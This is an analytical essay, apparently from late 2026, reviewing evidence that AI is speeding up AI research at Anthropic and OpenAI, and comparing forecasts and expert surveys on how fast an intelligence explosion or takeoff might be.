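A company can also get a single jump in ability by training a much bigger model and then return to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could explain Claude Mythos Preview this way. The unreleased models are evidence against this explanation because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

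Part of the speed-up could still be a one-time jump rather than a steeper trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. With the November data, we can therefore reject the objection that one big model explains the whole speed-up, but we can't tell how much of it that model explains.

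### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic has used more training compute every year, but the earlier trend already included that growth, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR had the company's compute data to check this.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this judgment very uncertain and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's contribution. One researcher told METR that people now try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

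The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in a comment on METR's findings (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024). Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it began training models to reason. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled.

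Epoch AI has found some evidence that reasoning training can have such a large effect. On three measures of ability, reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

For late 2025, nostalgebraist's alternative explanation is a good one, and METR's own view of that period is compatible with it. METR's claim about AI is mainly about October 2026. But Anthropic redacted the reasons for that claim, so outsiders can't tell whether METR has ruled out nostalgebraist's explanation.

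Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different problem. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli calculates that AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration once the extra research compute is counted. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can expand its experiments without training larger models.

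You could reasonably credit AI with the extra computing power too, since AI made it worth buying. But in a takeoff driven by software alone, only the speed-up from labour could happen again.

### The missing evidence and Anthropic's threshold

METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic withheld evidence from readers, including estimates of algorithmic progress, other key measures, and details of possible bottlenecks, which it said could help other developers accelerate. Anthropic had already explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to see sensitive information it couldn't publish.

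This is much better than no outside check, but readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team could have reached a different conclusion from the same data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. The redactions particularly weaken this finding, because economists who expect computing power to become a bottleneck can't check it.

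The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research.
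2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's statements moved towards this threshold during 2026. In April, it said that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

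METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but judged that the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. A few days before the review was published, Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

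Based on METR's report, Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But nobody can say exactly when it did. If the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It shows how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. The usual measure is loss:

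loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to guess between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on code it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

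Growth in compute alone wouldn't normally produce this pattern. Under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute, so steady growth in compute should flatten the curve. Something else must have changed at OpenAI, such as how fast its training runs grew or how good its methods were.

AI may have contributed to the sudden fall in loss, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied two years of human discoveries at once, and then used computing power it had been unable to use well. If so, loss would have fallen suddenly without much help from AI.

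The figure of seven is also large partly because loss had fallen so little before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. But GPT-5.2 was much more capable, because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training. Loss therefore didn't reflect most of OpenAI's progress in those years, and a sudden fall in loss doesn't show that overall progress has sped up sevenfold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about later training and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

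OpenAI's scores on ECI, which do reflect later training, show no break like the one in its loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR researchers, who suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output before they answer. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set was small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort comparisons between early and later models.

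The loss data are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026. They are weak evidence that AI was the reason.

### How much faster do researchers work?

METR also produced the best-known evidence that people's impressions of AI can be unreliable. In its randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on some tasks with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, according to a summary by METR researcher Kwa (2026).

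Models have improved enormously since then, and so have the reported gains.

| When | Whose work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Open-source developers in METR's trial | About 20% slower when measured, about 20% faster by their own estimate |
| By mid-2026 | Engineers and researchers in a METR survey | About 2 times as productive, by their own estimate |
| March 2026 | Anthropic staff | 4 times the output, by the median estimate |
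| October 2026 | Anthropic staff | 12 times as fast, by the average estimate |

Only the first row compares what people believed with what happened. METR hoped to measure the effect again, but by then developers were so reluctant to work without AI that a randomised trial was no longer workable. This suggests that they found AI useful, although some may just have found working with it more pleasant.

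The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, an office messaging service, where staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February risk report, had already criticised a more formal staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

People can easily overestimate how much AI speeds them up. They notice when it writes in a minute what would have taken them an hour, but may forget the time they spend checking and correcting it. They also use AI for work they would never have done by hand. For example, if AI cuts a ten-hour task to one hour, but the result is only as valuable as an hour and a half of ordinary work, the researcher experiences a tenfold speed-up but gains only the equivalent of half an hour of work.

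The developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about one and a half. That error is large, but not large enough to explain away the recent reports. The same proportional error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to a little under threefold. The error may not stay the same size, though, especially when people are estimating much larger effects.

Kwa tried to avoid the problem by starting with how much code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI doesn't help with anything else:

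researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's estimate of the uplift barely depends on how easily coding can replace other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If other work is a bottleneck, AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce so much extra code, which leaves researchers more time for everything else. If coding is a good substitute, researchers can spend nearly all their time on it, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the extra code.

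The bigger problem is that eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much useful code. Developers in METR's trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they used AI. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, Kwa's estimate falls to about two. Kwa settles on 2.5, which excludes any help with work other than coding.

When AI makes researchers more productive, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments still need computing power. Using the model that Tadepalli later used, Kwa calculates that research becomes about 1.8 times as fast when researchers are 2.8 times as productive. To double the pace of research, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive.

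Cotra works in the opposite direction and asks how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must be if METR is right:

1. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute is still growing at the same rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software contributed two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.
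2. If labour and experimental compute matter equally to software research, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase in software progress, which takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

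Cotra points out that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported, so a twelvefold personal speed-up and a doubled rate of progress can both be true. The match doesn't independently confirm either, because Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubling could be the start of an explosion or as far as the feedback loop goes. To tell which, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on ECI raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of their own productivity gains, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents came out.

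Each point in effect makes the next one about 15% harder to gain, so the threshold for keeping progress steady is a productivity increase of about 15% per point. If the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed, progress will be about 40% slower after ten points if each point adds only 9% to productivity, and about 50% faster if each adds 20%.

Cunningham and colleagues published these figures in September, before METR's assessment, and they say that the effect of each point is growing. Even the polls at Anthropic, from the November evidence, don't clearly push that effect past 15%. According to dprkay, METR's trend for Anthropic's models has been rising by about 29 points a year. If a point means the same on both indexes, and the whole twelvefold gain came within the last year, each point would have raised productivity by 12^(1/29) − 1, or about 9%. Reaching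 15% per point would have taken a gain of more than fiftyfold over the same 29 points.

This check is rough because it gives an average over the year, and the most recent points may have added more than the earlier ones. The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how quickly AI research gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues say the most useful new data would be on how fast software improves inside the companies, how they divide their research spending, and how many technical advances come from AI. Anthropic showed METR its estimates of algorithmic progress but didn't let METR publish them.

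METR's result counts against the view that a shortage of computing power stops extra labour from helping. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it rules out the strongest versions of this view, because labour has grown much faster than before while growth in compute hasn't sped up. For example, in the harmonic-mean model, unlimited labour can at most double research output. That model is too pessimistic if Cotra is right that software progress has sped up by more than a factor of two, mostly because of AI labour. But if Tadepalli is right that research compute also grew faster, this conclusion is much weaker.

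Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will fully automate AI research soon, and moderately more likely that progress will keep accelerating after that. AI has added more research labour than Davidson expected, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and some of the best algorithms may work only with ever larger training runs. Davidson thinks further acceleration "could go either way". Even without it, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

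## How fast do the detailed forecasts say a takeoff would be?

The detailed forecasts all give a fast takeoff a real chance, and some recent ones put the odds at about even. They are hard to compare because the forecasters measure takeoff between different start and end points.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model of the period between when AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and when it could do all of them. The model tracks what AI is able to do, and businesses might take much longer to hand the tasks over.

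Davidson combines training compute and better algorithms into one quantity, effective compute, which doubles if either of them doubles. The length of the period then depends on two numbers:

1. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.
2. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and possibly a hundredfold, because companies would spend more and AI would help with the research.

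AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 5.7 years if it improved fivefold a year, or in two years if it improved a hundredfold a year. Assuming that AI able to do every task arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 50% chance that the takeoff would last less than three years, a 25% chance of less than one year, and a 10% chance of less than three months.

The size of the gap is mostly guesswork. Human brains are about three times as big as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as big takes about ten times as much compute. If chimpanzees can't do even 20% of our tasks, the gap might be only tenfold. On the other hand, machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, mostly in farming, using methods that didn't help with the rest. AI could similarly learn to do 20% of today's tasks and still be very far from doing the others.

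Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI to follow within another year, unless people chose to go slower. "Takeoff" usually means only that final year, so the forecast is less cautious than it looks.

### Years of progress in one year

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) models the later period, starting when AI has fully automated AI research and holding computing power fixed. The model's four main inputs are how much research speeds up when the AI researchers start work, the returns to research effort (*r*), how far software is from its limits, and how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel.

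Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about three years after GPT-4, and its time horizon is roughly 200 times as long. A gain of that size, starting from AI that can already do all AI research, might well count as a fast takeoff. More than ten years of progress in less than one is closer to what most people mean by an intelligence explosion.

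Davidson and Houlden also describe what a millionfold gain in software might look like, using an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company that started with 30,000 AIs as good as top experts would end up with 30 million, each thinking four times as fast as before and considerably more capable. But they call their model "extremely basic" and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

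### How *AI 2027* gets to superintelligence in a year

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028 by then. The group kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely single year.

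AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the takeoff into gaps between four milestones. It estimates how long human researchers would take to cross each gap without AI, then adjusts for how much AI would speed up their work.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Research speed-up | Human-only time to next milestone | Time with the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and in many copies | 5 times | 4 years | About 5 months |
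| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's job, but faster and in many copies | 25 times | 19 years | About 3.5 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 times | 95 years | About 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 times | – | – |

You can calculate the last column from the others if you assume the speed-up grows smoothly between milestones. The whole takeoff lasts about ten months, and in that time AI does research that would take people 118 years.

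This result depends heavily on the assumed speed-ups, which are judgments. If they were all half as large, the takeoff would last about 20 months. If scarce computing power limited AI's speed-up of research to at most tenfold, the last two gaps alone would take over 11 years.

The human-only times are no more certain. There is no example of a researcher vastly better than the best human, so the group defined this milestone relative to earlier ones. The step up to it from a superhuman AI researcher is twice the step from an automated version of a median researcher at a leading company to a superhuman AI researcher. This makes the milestone more definite, but forecasters still have to guess how many years of research the step would take.

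Critics objected most to the curve the group used to predict when the takeoff would start. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extrapolates METR's time horizons to the point where AI is a superhuman coder. In the faster version of the curve, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one second or one hour. How good AI is today therefore hardly affects the forecast.

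The group now accepts much of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, and that different views about the shape of the curve can lead to vastly different predictions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project had already moved its forecast for full coding automation three to five years later than in the original model, in large part because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point (*AI Futures Model*, 2025).

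The curve affects when the takeoff starts but not how long it lasts, so you could reject it completely and still expect a ten-month takeoff once superhuman coders exist.

### How the scenario has fared

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and judged that measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to the period from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% of the predicted one.

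The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion the group had predicted. The group expected the best score on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace the group had intended to predict, but at only 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error.

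A score of 75% is good for such a specific forecast, but it is weak evidence about takeoff speed because the grades cover the years before AI automates coding. The scenario's boldest assumptions, speed-ups of 25 to 2,000 times, apply only after that.

The forecasters disagreed about how long that later period would last. In February, Kokotajlo's median time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. In August, the AI Futures Project added the time it takes to retrain an AI system with new algorithms to its takeoff model. This made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower.

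### The November update

In November, the group took METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the same measure had been well behind the other measures.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They say AI reaches this level roughly when a company would choose AI researchers without people over the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. If both milestones fall in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

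Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
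| Run the group's full model, keeping only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The earliest date is also the most doubtful. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The group kept the model and discarded the simulations that didn't match. That makes sense if the model is sound and something unlikely happened. But such a surprising result could also mean the model is wrong, in which case the few simulations that match don't reliably predict what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model and couldn't reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

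### Cotra's extrapolation

Four days before the group's update, Cotra used the same METR report to argue that superintelligence could arrive within a year. Cotra estimated that AI has made Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive. If better models make them more productive still, each gain will arrive sooner than the last, and a naive extrapolation gives that timeline.

The forecast is so short because it assumes that the acceleration compounds. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace of progress. Anthropic now makes a year's worth of that progress in six months. The table shows how long all ten years' worth would take, depending on how much each year's worth speeds up the next.

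| Increase in pace after each year's worth of progress | Time to make ten years' worth |
|---|---|
| None | 5 years |
| 20% | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 18 months |
| 100% | 12 months |

METR's main analysis gives only an average pace since October 2025, so it can't show which row is right. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how much each ECI point adds to research productivity suggests that compounding isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cotra's one-year figure is conditional on acceleration compounding, and people can easily leave out that condition when they repeat the figure.

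### One chance in three, and slower views

Christiano, who has long argued for a gradual takeoff, now thinks a very fast one could be close. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave a personal estimate of about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. AI can't yet do everything a human researcher can, so superintelligence within a year would mean a fast takeoff. His odds of a fast takeoff at any date, with no slowdown, must therefore be at least that high. He also put a fast takeoff at about one in three in 2018, but that estimate was about how quickly the economy would grow whenever powerful AI arrived.

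Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts both the cause and the consequences. People who expect a slow takeoff often argue that even a superhuman AI researcher would have to collect data from other kinds of work before it could beat experts at everything. METR's report on the automation of AI research contains no evidence about that step.

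Tadepalli also tests how much AI could be helping. He had earlier explained most of the speed-up by supposing that AI made every researcher at Anthropic work seven times as fast. If that were true, then in the model he uses, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. This is because extra researchers duplicate one another's work, so making everyone seven times as fast is worth about as much as having fifty times as many researchers.

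OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. In the same model, that implies people work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. This is a good reason to doubt the largest self-reported gains, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the answers leave out whatever OpenAI's researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2. Anthropic's researchers may also have gained more than OpenAI's. Tadepalli himself thinks the true effect is larger than the survey implies.

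Other observers are in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Davidson, whose 2023 model started this line of work, is less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project is.

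Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason not to dismiss forecasts of a fast takeoff just because they sound extreme, but predictions about takeoff itself can't be scored until one happens.

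### What moves the results

The table compares what each forecast measures.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Main inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Size of the gap, growth of effective compute | 50% under three years, 25% under one |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | Up to a year later | Initial speed-up, *r*, limits, parallel work | 60% for over three years' progress, 20% for over ten |
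| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Human-only times, assumed speed-ups | About ten months |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually everything | METR's estimate, several trends | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | METR's estimate, compounding | Under a year if acceleration compounds |
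| Christiano, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Personal judgment | One in three within a year |

The first three forecasts are of how long a process takes once it begins, while the last three are of a date, so they also depend on how close AI is to automating research today. Someone could think Cotra's date is far too early and still expect a takeoff in the 2030s that lasts a few months.

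The starting point greatly affects the odds. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff in less than a year at 25% when he measured from AI able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks. The chance fell to 10% when he measured from AI able to do 20% of AI research to AI able to do all of it. He expected AI to automate AI research early, so progress would already be fast by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks. The odds rise if the final goal is easier to reach. When he assumed that AI able to do every task would need a hundred-thousandth as much training compute as his median estimate, the chance of less than a year rose from 25% to 40%.

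The most influential input to the November forecasts is METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic. METR's range for the overall speed-up is so wide that AI's own contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6 times. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. A result at the low end would therefore have matched his expectation and given the forecasters much less reason to change their minds. In August, Lifland's median date for the full automation of coding alone was January 2030.

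The short forecasts from Cotra and the AI Futures Project aren't independent, because both draw on METR's report. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as a reaction to it too. If METR is wrong, all of these forecasts will probably be wrong in the same direction, and Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking METR's conclusions. The other evidence isn't very independent either. Six weeks before the report, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the figures on how much research AI does also come from Anthropic. A similar assessment inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind would test these forecasts much better than another extrapolation from Anthropic's data.

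## What do academics think of the case so far?

Most AI researchers surveyed give an intelligence explosion a real chance, but only about three in ten call it likely. They typically expect AI to take years or decades to go from human level to far beyond it. However, the newest published survey of this kind is from October 2023, when AI agents could do very little research. In interviews from 2025, researchers at AI companies were much more convinced than academics.

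### What machine-learning researchers told surveyors

AI Impacts has published the results of three surveys in which AI researchers rated how likely the same argument is to be broadly correct. The argument is roughly that if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

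*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results from a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts repeated the question at the same conferences in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and extended it to six conferences and journals in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

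| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the survey | 352 (21% of those invited) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| People who got this question | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| Argument likely or quite likely to be correct | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| About an even chance | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely or quite unlikely | 50% | 46% | 47% |
| Median chance of vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of human level | 10% | 10% | 10% |
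| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The small changes between rounds mean little, because with a few hundred answers each percentage could easily be off by five points. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their analysis of the 2023 round, that the median participant didn't expect an explosion but thought it had a substantial probability.

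The question about the feedback loop concerns all technology and allows up to five years, so it isn't quite about fast takeoff. The last two rows address fast takeoff more directly, and suggest that the typical respondent considers a takeoff of two years or less possible but much less likely than a longer one.

But the period these questions cover starts very late, because "human level" here means that machines can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. An explosion in AI research could start with AI that can't wire a house, and could then bring AI to human level at the remaining tasks.

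Survey respondents didn't expect AI research to be automated early. In 2016, their median estimates of how long it would take before AI could replace AI researchers ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgeons. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which occupation would be among the last to be automated, more respondents named computing and mathematical jobs than any other kind. If AI research were one of the last jobs that AI could do, an explosion in AI research would come too late to speed up the automation of most other jobs.

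So far, respondents have greatly underestimated how quickly AI would advance at research. In 2023, they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. An OpenAI model solved one in 2026. This undermines their reason for expecting the automation of AI research to come late, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about how long a takeoff would last.

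Academics' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, one group gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. Another group, asked about every occupation instead, gave 2116. Doing every occupation shouldn't be much harder than doing every task, so a gap of almost seventy years suggests that many people were guessing.

One result from a 2023 AI Impacts survey supports the sceptics. The survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. If they are right, adding millions of AI researchers without more computers might help less than the simpler growth models imply. But respondents thought every input mattered a lot,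 and suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%, so some may have misread the question.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think this effect was small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and only about 10% reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version of the survey in October 2025.

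AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when the *FAQ* was published. More recent surveys have asked different questions or had fewer respondents. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about AI-driven acceleration, but only in a pilot with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

The institute's larger panel answered questions about AI research in November and December 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows how quickly expert forecasts go out of date, though it gives no probability of an explosion. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than forecast. That score was only five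 problems out of 15, so it is weak evidence about AI in general.

### Company researchers and university researchers

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked for the reasons behind such opinions by interviewing 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, including three professors and five PhD students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

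Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power, so many of them were evidently worried about an explosion they didn't particularly expect.

We can't tell from these numbers what most AI researchers think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had published or presented work on closely related topics. They found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from the AI safety training programme that funded the study. One author alone sorted the answers into themes, and Anthropic's Claude classified the transcripts for the charts.

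The study is more useful for its account of how company researchers and academics disagree. Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path of steady improvement from coding assistants to automated AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would overcome.

Company researchers relied heavily on experience. One said that people inside the companies remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and which objections from those years turned out to be false. They also regularly discuss recursive improvement at work, and their managers encourage it.

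Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI. One professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. A student said that anyone who raised the subject risked looking like a crackpot. Sceptics also pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

Researchers at AI companies see evidence that academics can't, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. Academics have less to gain from excitement about AI, but several admitted that they had hardly considered the question. If academics avoid the subject because it might damage their careers, their silence isn't much evidence that the case is weak.

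The divide had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe. A PhD student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient pretraining methods within a year or two. A software explosion could progress a long way through such improvements without any paradigm shift.

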